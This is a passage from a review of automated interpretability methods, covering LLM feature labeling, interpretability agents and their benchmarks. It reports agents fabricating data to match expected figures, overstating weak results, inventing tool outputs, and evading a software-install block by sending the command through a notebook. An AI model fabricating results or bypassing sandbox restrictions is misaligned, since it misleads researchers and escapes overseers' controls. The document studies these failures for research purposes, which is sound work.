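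In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) have a language model, GPT-5 mini, group the features. The model first describes every feature, then forms groups from the 50 most influential ones, assigns the others in batches of 50, and finally merges, renames or drops groups. This costs about 5 cents for a graph cut down to 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with nearly 600.

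Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group neurons by what they do on a set of prompts, before anyone has described them. For each pair of neurons, they measure how similar the two are in which input tokens drive them ($a$) and in which output tokens they promote ($b$). They combine these as

$$\frac{2ab}{a+b},$$

after replacing negative values with 0. Two neurons with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$ get a similarity of 0.18, while an ordinary average would give 0.5. This helps to separate neurons that respond to the same word but have different effects. Language models then describe each group's inputs and outputs and summarise the two descriptions in a short label.

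### Comparing automatic and human groups

Patel and colleagues compared their groups with human-made groups on 15 graphs. In feature detection, a scorer reads a group's description and picks which one of ten feature descriptions belongs to the group. In text detection, it picks the five passages out of ten that activate the group's features.

| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|
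| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The automatic groups have an advantage in feature detection because GPT-5 mini formed them from the same kind of descriptions that the test uses. The test would not reveal whether those descriptions were wrong. Text detection compares the descriptions with real activating passages, and on this test the automatic and human groups score nearly the same.

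Arora and colleagues had an expert and language models describe the same eight human-made groups, and scored how well the descriptions predicted each group's inputs and outputs. The models nearly matched the expert on inputs (0.77 against 0.78) and did better on outputs (0.81 against 0.65), though they had an advantage because only the best of their 20 attempts was used.

### How a false account can look coherent

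If each label in a five-step explanation had an 80 percent chance of being right and errors were independent, all five would be right only about a third of the time. The errors probably aren't independent, which makes them harder to spot. Patel and colleagues' explainer is given the original prompt while it labels the features, so it can base its labels on what the graph should contain. In the made-up graph, suppose that C and D respond to places anywhere in the American South. The explainer might still label them "Texas" because the prompt mentions Dallas. Even with those wrong labels, the diagram would show the same plausible route from Dallas to Austin, and every link could be numerically correct.

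Later steps can hide the error further. Patel and colleagues ask for a "cohesive attribution graph" in their grouping prompt, and their last pass drops groups with no clear connection to the prompt's reasoning or the predicted answer. This makes the graph easier to read, but it may remove evidence that the model reached its answer in an unexpected way. HyVE has a similar weakness, because it uses accepted explanations as context when explaining the next component. If none of its three hypotheses for a component passes, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation, which can end up in the summary of the circuit.

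A graph can also be coherent without explaining how the model reaches its answer. Earlier work had found that language models add numbers along two parallel routes, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition prompts. On a sample of 20 graphs, the groups scored 87 percent on feature detection and 70 percent on text detection, compared with 10 and 50 percent for guessing. But only 12 of the 1,885 groups had names that described a step in the arithmetic. Most had names such as "plus sign" or "digit tokens".

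### Intervening on a group

The best way to catch a wrong label is to change the group's activity and check for the specific effect that the label predicts. Suppressing the "Texas" group in the made-up graph is not enough, because "Austin" would probably become less likely even if the group represented "the South". A stricter test would use a prompt about Oakland, suppressing the "California" group and amplifying the "Texas" group. If the labels are right, the answer should change from Sacramento to Austin.

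Birardi and Paulo ran swaps like this between all 50 states. They suppressed one state's groups and amplified another's, and the model gave the second state's capital in 72.8 percent of 2,450 pairs. This happened in 0.7 percent of pairs when they used random features from the same layers, and in 4.2 percent when they used features chosen only for similar total influence. The labels therefore carry information about what the features do. The success rate was lower for some other subjects, at 41.7 percent for the founders of companies and 18.9 percent for the first names of painters.

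These rates are the best case, because the researchers tried several combinations of groups and strengths for each pair. Some combinations included the group for the answer itself, and amplifying "say Austin" can produce "Austin" even if the rest of the diagram is wrong. Swapping only the state is therefore better evidence for the route.

Patel and colleagues found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals. GPT-5 mini could easily have guessed what to call that group, so the count matters less than their intervention, in which suppressing the group made the correct capital less likely and amplifying it made the capital more likely.

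They also had GPT-5.4 rate 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, then looked at the ten most promising and found two interesting. One was for "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which the model continued with "Fork". Several groups related to rivers were active, although the text doesn't mention water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead. But "North Fork" is a common river name, so the groups may only have helped to predict "Fork". Suppressing the groups after "Fork" and checking whether the model still writes about a river would help to separate the two explanations.

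Arora and colleagues' interventions support some labels and contradict others. On the Dallas prompt, removing the group "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 percent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 percent, much as the label would suggest. They also studied a prompt about leftover pills that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous advice. Without intervention, 28 percent of the answers were harmful:

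| Group | Harmful answers with the group removed | With its activity doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

Removing the first group had the effect expected from its label. Removing "medication safety deflection" should also have made harmful answers more common, but it eliminated them. Removing "unsafe pill advice framing" should have made harmful answers less common, but it doubled their number. Across variants of the prompt, stronger influence from the "deflection" group went with fewer harmful answers. This correlation was consistent with the label, so the problem became visible only when the group was removed.

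## Agents that design and run their own experiments

Researchers found that the label "medication safety deflection" was wrong only because they thought to remove the group and check the answers. An interpretability agent, which is a language model with tools, chooses such experiments itself. It can propose several labels, write inputs for which the labels predict different results, run those inputs through the subject model and revise the labels that fail.

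SAGE, the agent of Han and colleagues, did this for a feature of Qwen3-4B whose one-shot label was English negative contractions with "n't". It wrote sentences containing "won't" and "don't", found no activation on either, and narrowed the label to "can't". These sentences were useful because the two labels make different predictions about them. If A is the narrow label and B the broad one, a test result $r$ changes the odds between them to

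$$\frac{p(A \mid r)}{p(B \mid r)} = \frac{p(A)}{p(B)} \times \frac{p(r \mid A)}{p(r \mid B)}.$$

Both labels predict activity on "can't", so the last fraction is close to 1 and the agent learns almost nothing from another "can't" sentence. Now suppose the agent tests "won't", and the feature would be inactive 95 percent of the time if A were right and 5 percent of the time if B were. Seeing no activity then multiplies the odds in favour of A by 19. In practice, agents choose their tests by following a prompt, without calculating these odds.

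### From a first label to a final one

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe a system with two loops, one that finds features and one that improves their labels. The second loop works like this:

1. The agent starts from a one-shot label based on the feature's strongest examples.
2. It writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not.
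3. It runs all 24 through the subject model and records the activations.
4. It scores the label on seven measures, including detection, and ranks it against the other candidates on each. The label with the best average rank leads.
5. It looks at the measures on which the label did worst, writes a revised label and repeats the test.

One feature in the first layer of a Gemma 2 model went through four revisions. The effect size in the table is the difference in average activation between the two sets of prompts, divided by their standard deviation:

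| | Label (shortened) | Detection (F1) | Effect size | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | Knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology | 0.89 | 0.00 | 4.07 |
| Revision 1 | French colloquial expressions in informal discussions of technology | 1.00 | 2.24 | 2.28 |
| Revision 2 | Informal French phrases, particularly about technology and online communication | 1.00 | 2.53 | 1.92 |
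| Revision 3 | Informal French phrases about technology and troubleshooting | 1.00 | −0.72 | 3.50 |
| Revision 4 | Informal French expressions in discussions of technology | 1.00 | 1.39 | 3.21 |

The one-shot label left out the French, and prompts that matched the label activated the feature no more than the controls did. The detection scores barely reflect this failure. The test used only five activating and five inactive passages, and a score of 0.89 means the scorer missed one activating passage.

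The choice among the revisions is much less certain. The second and third have nearly the same meaning, yet the effect size is 2.53 for the second and −0.72 for the third, probably because the agent wrote different prompts. The second also benefits from an odd version of fuzzing, which marks random tokens in activating passages and gives a label credit if the scorer accepts them, so a loose label can score well. All four revisions keep the technology theme of the first label. Testing the feature on colloquial French about cooking would show whether it depends on that theme.

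The loop stops early if the leading label stays the same, its rank barely improves, and new controls reveal no more counterexamples. If two labels with different meanings do about equally well, the agent reports both and marks the feature as polysemantic. It did this for a feature that might respond either to code and equations or to terms from medical research.

### MAIA and experiments on images

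The early design for such agents came from work on vision models. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, gave GPT-4V, a model that can read images, a set of tools that it calls by writing short Python programs. MAIA, as they named the agent, can:

- fetch the 15 images from a standard collection that activate a unit most;
- generate new images from a text prompt;
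- edit an image, for example by adding antelope horns to a horse;
- ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which knows nothing of the earlier experiments, to describe the active regions;
- save results for later experiments.

Editing images lets MAIA change one thing at a time. If an image of a horse activates a unit only after horns are added, the horns are probably responsible. The fresh copy of the model isn't given the agent's hypothesis, to reduce confirmation bias.

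Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 units in each of three vision models. For each unit, they collected labels from MAIA, the earlier captioning model MILAN and human experts. A language model used each label to write prompts for images that should or should not activate the unit. The researchers pooled the prompts, and another model picked those that fitted each label best and worst. Pooling helps to expose incomplete labels. If a unit responds to trains and dogs but its label mentions only trains, the model may pick a dog prompt as one that should not activate the unit.

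MAIA's labels predicted activations better than MILAN's in all three models, and often as well as those of the experts, who used the same tools. But MAIA runs on GPT-4V, a far more capable model than MILAN, so the comparison with MILAN doesn't prove that the experiments helped. Removing either the real images or the generated ones lowered MAIA's scores somewhat, which suggests that the experiments did help.

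A practical test gives better evidence. The researchers trained a classifier on pictures of four dog breeds, each shown against its own typical background, then tested it on pictures with the backgrounds switched. MAIA examined 50 informative neurons and kept 22 that it labeled as responding to the dog rather than the background.

| Neurons used | Accuracy with switched backgrounds |
|---|---|
| All 512 (original model) | 73.1% |
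| The 50 informative neurons | 77.9% |
| 23 chosen by GPT-4V from fixed example images | 69.0% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | 83.7% |

The third and fourth rows use the same language model, so the difference between them comes from how it gathered evidence. This is a single data set with a deliberately strong flaw, but here experiments led to a better decision as well as a better description.

MAIA's tools were often unreliable. The image editor sometimes removed the wrong object or changed too much, and results improved when the researchers switched to a better image generator. They also found that MAIA needed human supervision to avoid confirmation bias and drawing conclusions from small samples. Later systems kept MAIA's basic design. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) can reuse results from earlier code, and *AnyBottle* (2026)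 still uses MAIA to label visual concepts, with an instruction to conclude after 25 rounds.

### Do agents write better labels for language-model features?

Parkhamchuk and Payne, in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, began with the faults of existing labels. They inspected 50 one-shot labels from the delphi pipeline, judged 19 of them faulty, and gave their agent tools for each kind of fault:

| Fault | Labels | Tools |
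|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | Examples from the whole activation range, and text written to confirm or break a hypothesis |
| Describes inputs when the feature is really about the output | 7 | A list of promoted tokens, and steering |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | Notes that the agent saves and rereads before it writes the final label |
| Factually wrong | 2 | Scoring and revision during the run |

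Their results are much less favourable to agents than the other two studies:

| | Model running the agent | Features | Cost per feature | Agent compared with one-shot labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | GPT-5 | 120 in three models | About 26,500 tokens per turn | Generative accuracy 0.59 against 0.30; simulation score 0.71 against 0.64 |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | GPT-4o mini / Gemini 2.5 Pro / Claude 4 Sonnet | 1,600 / 300 / 60 | $0.006 with GPT-4o mini | A revised label ranked first for 64% / 79% / 83% |
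| Parkhamchuk and Payne | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27 | $0.39 to $1.70 | Average of three scores 81.6% against 83.8% |

SAGE starts with four hypotheses drawn from the ten examples that activate the feature most strongly. After each test, it accepts a hypothesis, rejects it, refines it, or keeps it and tries different text. Its largest gain is in generative accuracy, the share of sentences written from the label that activate the feature strongly. The agent uses almost the same test to revise its labels, and a label that is too narrow can pass it. The gain in simulation score, which uses natural passages from the whole activation range, is only 0.07 on average and nearly zero in several layers of Qwen3-4B.

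In Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's comparison, each one-shot label competed against four revisions. If all five were equally good and ranked at random, a revision would win 80 percent of the time. The true chance rate is probably lower because revisions resemble each other, but the revisions' win rates of 79 and 83 percent are still little evidence of an improvement. With GPT-4o mini, the one-shot label won more often than any single revision did. A fairer test would compare the one-shot label with only the final label, on new prompts.

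Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent wrote better labels for some features on which delphi had failed. For example, delphi attributed one feature to the preposition "on", but the agent found that it responds to nouns about television. On average, though, the agent's labels were no better than delphi's. Human experts with similar tools scored 58 percent on detection, compared with 81 percent for the agent and 85 percent for delphi.

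The two researchers take this as weak evidence of a ceiling, where many features have no clean description for any method to find. The scores for the human labels suggest a problem with the scorer, which was also Claude Haiku 4.5, at least as much as they suggest a ceiling. One expert label, which covers "so far", "thus far" and "to date", scored 59 percent, while delphi's "the phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5 percent. If the expert label is correct, a scorer that applied it properly should have done about as well with it as with delphi's.

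A score like this can also lead an agent to experiment less. On one feature, the agent tested four theories in five rounds, then rephrased its label 45 times to seek a 2 percent gain without investigating further. It rarely used steering because detection and fuzzing don't reward correctly explaining how a feature affects the output. In several runs, it found a correct explanation and then replaced it with a worse one.

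### Finding the feature in the first place

An agent can also start from a question instead of a feature. In Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's first loop, the user might ask for features related to Spanish, and the agent collects prompts in Spanish and in other languages. A statistical test, corrected for the large number of features tested, then finds features that are more active in one group than the other. A language model screens the results. For Romance languages, it kept 18 of 2,453 candidates.

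They also tried this loop on a small code model in which other researchers had found four neurons involved in closing quotation marks. That analysis took about a day by hand. The agent found two of the four in under two minutes. It missed one because the neuron responds to single and double quotation marks alike, and the search only finds components that distinguish between groups of prompts.

### Research agents inside a laboratory

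Goodfire, an interpretability company, gives its agent Scribe a much freer role. The company's *You and Your Research Agent* describes how Scribe works in a notebook, where it can run code piece by piece and keep a large model loaded between experiments. When researchers asked it to find interesting features in Evo 2, a model of DNA, it found one that is active on genes for ribosomal RNA. Goodfire's researchers had already reported that feature, so they could tell that the finding was real.

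Open-ended research has no equivalent of the software tests that show whether code works, and Goodfire finds that its agents are biased towards optimism. When the agents could not obtain a data set, they sometimes made up data to produce the expected figure. They also called an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal" and accepted 100 percent accuracy that came from a bug. Goodfire has a second model review the work during or after the run. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written.

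It also runs several agents on the same question, which makes sense because a conclusion is more convincing when they reach it by different routes. There are then too few people to check the results.

### Reading the weights directly

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra can interpret some networks from their weights alone. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, it identified one network's task as playing the video game Pong. If this worked on large models, an agent could form hypotheses without first searching for text that activates the part it is studying.

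Reading a network from its weights has so far worked only on very small networks. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a study in which Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. A single feature's direction in a language model can contain that many numbers. *Weight Oracles* (2026) suggests why size is a problem. A language model trained to predict a small transformer's output from its weights could not learn to chain several multiplications in one pass, and at one stage it learned a shortcut that ignored the weights.

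For larger models, Astra needed to run experiments. IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, describes how Astra repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, which tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space. Astra had a Python environment and could run the model for up to 50 rounds. It traced the repetition to a direction written by two MLP layers and weakened that direction by changing 0.016 percent of the weights. The model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. A similar attempt on a small Gemma model that rarely repeated itself brought almost no gain, which fits the diagnosis.

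Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved, told the Hindustan Times that the ability probably comes from training on earlier experiments by people. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) examines whether access to weights helps an agent that can already run experiments, and concludes that it does not.

### When an agent is worth the cost

Labelling a million features with GPT-4o mini would cost about $200 with one-shot labelling and $6,100 with Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent. At Parkhamchuk and Payne's prices, it would cost between $390,000 and $1.7 million. The evidence doesn't justify spending that much on a whole dictionary. But a hundred features would cost at most $170 at the same prices, which is a small expense if someone plans to use those features to steer a model or support a safety claim. Agents are also worth using when a label fails on near misses, or when its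 fuzzing and detection scores disagree. They are rarely needed for features that respond to a single token.

Before using an agent, researchers should give the one-shot explainer the same number of attempts. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that a simple script, which tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring label, beat both delphi and their agent. Some of that advantage is probably luck or a better fit to the scorer, so researchers should compare the methods on passages that neither has used.

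The agent's log should contain every hypothesis, input and activation, including failed tests and discarded labels. Otherwise a reader can't tell a prediction that succeeded from the best of 45 attempts. The agent should save important findings outside its context as it works, because Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent lost track of early findings during long runs. Its code needs to run in an isolated environment, because Goodfire has seen agents get around a block on installing software by sending the same command through the notebook.

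For the final test, researchers should set aside natural passages from the whole activation range, along with near misses, and hide both the passages and the scores from the agent. A dozen controls are too few, because a label with a 20 percent false alarm rate would still pass all 12 about 7 percent of the time. Ruling out a 5 percent rate with reasonable confidence takes about 60 controls. Features that mainly affect the output also need a steering test, because otherwise the agent has no reason to investigate that effect.

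Researchers should set the stopping rule before the run. A sensible rule gives the agent a fixed budget and forbids it from rephrasing a label without running a new experiment. When the budget runs out, researchers should test the labels on a separate set of passages to choose which one to keep, because the last label is often not the best. The agent should also be allowed to report two meanings or no clear pattern, so that it doesn't force a single label on a feature that has no single meaning.

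## Testing interpretability agents

An agent can run many experiments, produce a detailed explanation of a component, and still be wrong. Researchers can score its label by how well it predicts the component's activity, but for a real component they have no correct explanation to compare the label with. They have tried testing agents on components whose function the researchers chose, asking agents to reproduce published findings, and reviewing agents' research when no correct answer is known.

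### Components with a planted function

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides more than 2,000 functions for agents to investigate. The agent chooses inputs and sees only the outputs. About half the functions take numbers, nearly as many change strings of letters, and the rest imitate parts of a language model. In this last group, the language model Vicuna-13B follows a hidden instruction, such as rating how closely a word relates to road transport, or naming the capital of any country outside South America. Some functions include complications found in real networks, such as noise, two unrelated concepts, or a small range of inputs where the rule does not hold.

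The best agent, which ran on GPT-4, failed to describe 48 percent of the functions adequately. It wrote accurate code for only 33 percent of the numeric functions and 23 percent of the string functions. Its verbal descriptions of string functions scored 0.82 on an easier test, in which an evaluator model picks which of three examples fits the description and guessing would score 0.33.

Schwettmann and colleagues also gave GPT-4 ten fixed examples, two related to the function and eight unrelated:

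| | Agent choosing its own inputs | Fixed examples only | Fixed examples, then experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Factual relations | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

On its own, the agent tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to spiders. Experiments helped with relations once the agent had a good starting point, but didn't help with concepts. The relation scores may also be too high. When a function had an exception, only two of its ten test questions covered that exception, so a description that missed it could still get eight right.

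Agents also misread their own results. One numeric function drops from 9.7 to 0.7 around x = 5.7. GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7, but reported that the drop was between −6 and 0. Llama 2 often did worse and invented outputs for functions it had never run.

SASC, which scores labels by the response to generated text, did better on a simpler set of planted functions. In *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) built 54 modules that each respond more strongly the closer a text is in meaning to a chosen phrase, such as "related to math". SASC recovered 88 percent of the phrases when its text came from a collection that matched the module, 67 percent when the collection was chosen at random, and 68 percent when the researchers added heavy noise to the responses. Without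 the scoring step, it recovered 75, 54 and 46 percent, so scoring helped most when the responses were noisy.

Some of SASC's wrong labels were close to the correct ones, such as "negative language and criticism" for "derogatory", while others, such as "language" for "ungrammatical", missed the meaning. Labels with higher scores were correct more often, which is good evidence that the score is useful for modules of this kind. Singh and colleagues also tested SASC on BERT, where they had no correct labels to compare against. SASC's labels scored higher than human ones 61 percent of the time there, but SASC uses the same score to choose its labels.

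Rott Shaham and colleagues made synthetic vision neurons with known descriptions to test MAIA, and report that its descriptions were comparable to those of human experts. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, for real neurons the team instead had to measure how well the descriptions predicted behaviour on unseen data.

Success on planted functions may not carry over to real networks, because every planted function has a correct description and most have a short one. An agent that always finds a neat pattern would do well on them, but would mislead its users about a real feature that has no such pattern. Failure is more informative, because an agent that overlooks an exception in a simple function will probably overlook exceptions in a real network too.

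### Whether access to the internals helps

In FIND, agents see only inputs and outputs. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether looking inside a model adds anything to that evidence. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or violating a safety policy. Each copy learned a random decision tree that uses one to four of the ten facts in the prompt. For example, a copy might output "yes" only if logging is off and oversight is low.

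A third of the copies also learned to explain their real rule, a third learned no explanations, and a third learned to cite facts that played no part in the decision. This matters because a tool that reads the internals may look useful when the tester could simply have asked the model. Zhong and colleagues put a limit on what a tool can add:

$$\text{gain in accuracy} \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

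$Y$ is the model's decision on a new input $X$, $W$ is the tool's output, $D$ is the list of decisions already seen and $V$ is the model's own explanation. $I$ measures, in nats, how much information $W$ adds about $Y$ beyond what $X$, $D$ and $V$ provide. If $I$ is 0.02 nats, the tool can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If the explanation already reveals the rule, the tool adds no information.

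GPT-5.1 saw ten decisions, plus the output of one tool, and proposed a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied the rule to 90 new inputs. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions:

| Evidence besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
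| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Labelled SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Gradients measure how sensitive the decision is to each part of the input, and relevance patching refines the same idea. These two methods helped by about 3 to 5 points when the model gave no explanation or a false one. SAE features and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the gradient methods picked out facts that affected the decision, while the SAE scores were no better than chance at telling those facts from the rest.

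A simple program rivaled the gain from gradients without looking inside the model. It took a vote among decision trees consistent with the ten examples and scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 percent. The program had the advantage of knowing that the rule was a decision tree, but its result suggests that some of the difficulty lay in reasoning from ten examples.

Zhong and colleagues argue that real audits will be harder, since their rules are simple and every relevant fact has a name. That seems right for most tools, but the test may be unusually hard for SAEs. The SAE dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, not from the retrained copies, so they may lack a feature for a rule that a copy learned later. GPT-5.1 also couldn't choose its own queries, so this tests the tools more than agents. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) similarly reports that current tools such as activation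 oracles do not clearly help agents.

### Repeating published findings

Real networks have no planted answers, but an agent's conclusions can be compared with descriptions that people have written of parts of those networks. Such descriptions can be an unreliable standard. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) scored automatic labels by how similar their wording was to the descriptions people had written for MILAN. Labeling every neuron "depictions" scored higher than any real method, probably because the human descriptions varied so much that a generic word was the safest match.

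Published circuits are a better target because researchers have studied them in detail. Haklay and colleagues took six circuit analyses from earlier papers, covering models from GPT-2 small to LLaMA-7B. The best-known analysis concerns indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Two of the six analyses cover this task, each in a different model. The other four involve comparing years, forming acronyms, identifying coloured objects and remembering what is in a box.

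The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received a list of the components in each circuit and had to work out what each component did. It proposed three to five hypotheses per round and tested them with the usual tools for attention heads and MLP layers. Claude then grouped the components by function. As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model a fixed set of results from the same tools and asked for an answer in one pass. GPT-5 judged both systems by matching each description to one of the roles in the original paper.

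The agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component over 4.5 rounds, and did no better overall than the one-shot baseline. Both systems came fairly close to the published accounts but did not consistently match them.

The experiments still had some value, because they let the agent check whether a head behaved the same way with other verbs, or with companies in place of people, which the baseline couldn't do. The scoring didn't reward these checks, because the judge only had to match a description to one of two to seven roles. For a circuit with two roles, random matching would be right half the time.

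The published roles are not always reliable either. One of these circuits includes the Pythia-160M head that met its "previous-token" description only 42 percent of the time. Haklay and colleagues tested that head on 150 passages of general text because the agent's experiments had not consistently shown the expected pattern. The original label may still be accurate for IOI prompts, which are much more uniform, but an agent could lose marks for correctly reporting the inconsistency. In the box task, both systems also found heads that did not consistently behave as the paper describes.

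### Remembering the answer

Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results. Claude listed the circuit's heads by layer and number, along with their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorized the paper. For the box task, Claude could guess an algorithm much like the published one.

The agent's ordinary output did not reveal this. The agent never mentioned recognising the task, most of its descriptions avoided the paper's vocabulary, and its answers were imperfect. One description from the one-shot system did use the paper's term "name mover", but a tester who looked only for copied phrases would probably have missed the problem.

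To find out how much the systems relied on memory, the researchers scrambled the evidence. They shuffled the numbers in each tool's output and mixed them with the real ones:

$$(1-\alpha) \times \text{real result} + \alpha \times \text{shuffled result}$$

The noise level $\alpha$ ranges from 0, where the evidence is intact, to 1, where it is entirely scrambled. Accuracy hardly changed at moderate noise but fell substantially once $\alpha$ rose above 0.7. If Claude had been reciting the paper, scrambling the evidence should have made little difference, so Claude must have used the evidence.

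The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret, because stable accuracy there could come from memory or from good analysis. Suppose a head gives the right name an attention weight of 0.8. At $\alpha = 0.7$, that name still has a weight of at least 0.24. If the shuffled peak lands on a different word in each prompt, a careful reader could recover the pattern by comparing prompts. The fall in accuracy at higher values of $\alpha$ doesn't rule out memory either, because knowing the published answer may help an agent interpret otherwise puzzling evidence.

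Claude Opus 4.1 dates from 2025. Newer models may be better at experiments, but their training data probably also includes more published circuits. A fairer test would use unpublished findings, or findings published after the agent's training cutoff.

### Swapping components instead of comparing descriptions

Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely affect the model. They swap the weights that determine where the heads look (QK), then separately the weights that determine what they copy (OV), and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change:

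$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{QK}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the swap changes nothing. The silhouette score then checks whether heads are closer to their own group than to others. If a head's average distance is $a$ to the rest of its group and $b$ to the nearest other group, its score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

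With $a = 0.20$ and $b = 0.25$, for example, the score is 0.2. A negative score means that the head fits another group better. These are the averages for five of the circuits:

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
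| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Contents of boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems did better than random grouping but mostly worse than the human researchers. In four of the five circuits, groupings with higher scores tended to agree better with the published ones, but in the Pythia circuit there was almost no relation.

The test covers only attention heads, and it scores only how the agent groups them, so an agent could get the same score even if its description of every group were false. Two heads in different layers might also do the same job but read their inputs in different forms, so that swapping them disrupts the model anyway. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept. For now, it is most useful for choosing between several runs of the same agent, whose groupings vary a lot.

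### Finding a feature for a concept

Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAESCIENTIST-BENCH*, give agents a more open task. The agent receives a concept, such as text in Portuguese or reports of clinical symptoms, and must find the feature that best represents it among the 131,072 in a Gemma 2 9B dictionary. It writes its own test passages and decides which features to compare and when to stop. After it submits a feature, the researchers compare it with an expert's choice on three measures:

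- **Rank.** How high the feature's activation ranks in the whole dictionary on passages with the concept. Matching the expert's feature gives 100.
- **Selectivity.** How well the activation separates passages with the concept from others, including near misses such as English text about Portuguese. Perfect separation gives 100.
- **Steering.** How much amplifying the feature brings the concept into the model's answers, beyond what the unchanged model or a random direction produces. The maximum is 100.

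Ten current models tried 20 concepts, three times each. These are the averages for four of them:

| | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's features | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |

The agents nearly matched the expert at finding selective features but got only about half the expert's steering score. Tan and colleagues see this as a weakness in finding features with causal effects. However, the comparison is not quite fair, because the agents could only measure activations and could not try steering before they submitted a feature, while some of the expert's features came from public presets for steering.

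An agent can also find a good feature and still get a low overall score. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol found a feature that separated the test passages perfectly and steered slightly better than the expert's (88.8 against 85.0). Its overall score was only 64.2 because other features were more strongly active on the same text.

The search logs reveal more than the averages. When Claude Opus 5 searched for a cat feature, it tested a promising candidate on "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter". The candidate was active on both, so the agent concluded that it detected the letters "cat" and rejected it. In one of its searches for a Portuguese feature, the same model wrote equally good controls but ignored the results, submitting a feature with an activation of 3.81 on a Portuguese sentence and 4.50 on the English translation. Another model, GLM-5.2, measured an activation of 70.25 on a medical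 history that mentioned no symptoms and dismissed it as negligible. Three years after FIND, agents design better experiments, but they still sometimes draw conclusions that their own measurements contradict.

Tan and colleagues supply the concept, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can decide what is worth looking for or recognise that a dictionary has no suitable feature.

### Reviewing a complete project

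When an agent chooses its own hypothesis, reviewers have to judge the whole investigation. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) automates this review with MechEvalAgent, which is built on the coding agent Claude Code. MechEvalAgent checks whether the conclusions follow from the results, runs the code, and has a fresh session repeat the experiments without seeing the report. It also tests whether the findings hold for new data or another model.

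The evaluation covered 30 projects. Agents produced 20 of them, of which ten replicated known work and ten addressed open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. People wrote the other ten. More than 90 percent of the projects failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80 percent failed at least one check of coherence. The standard was strict, since a single failure in any of three runs counted.

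Several failures would have been invisible to someone who read only the report:

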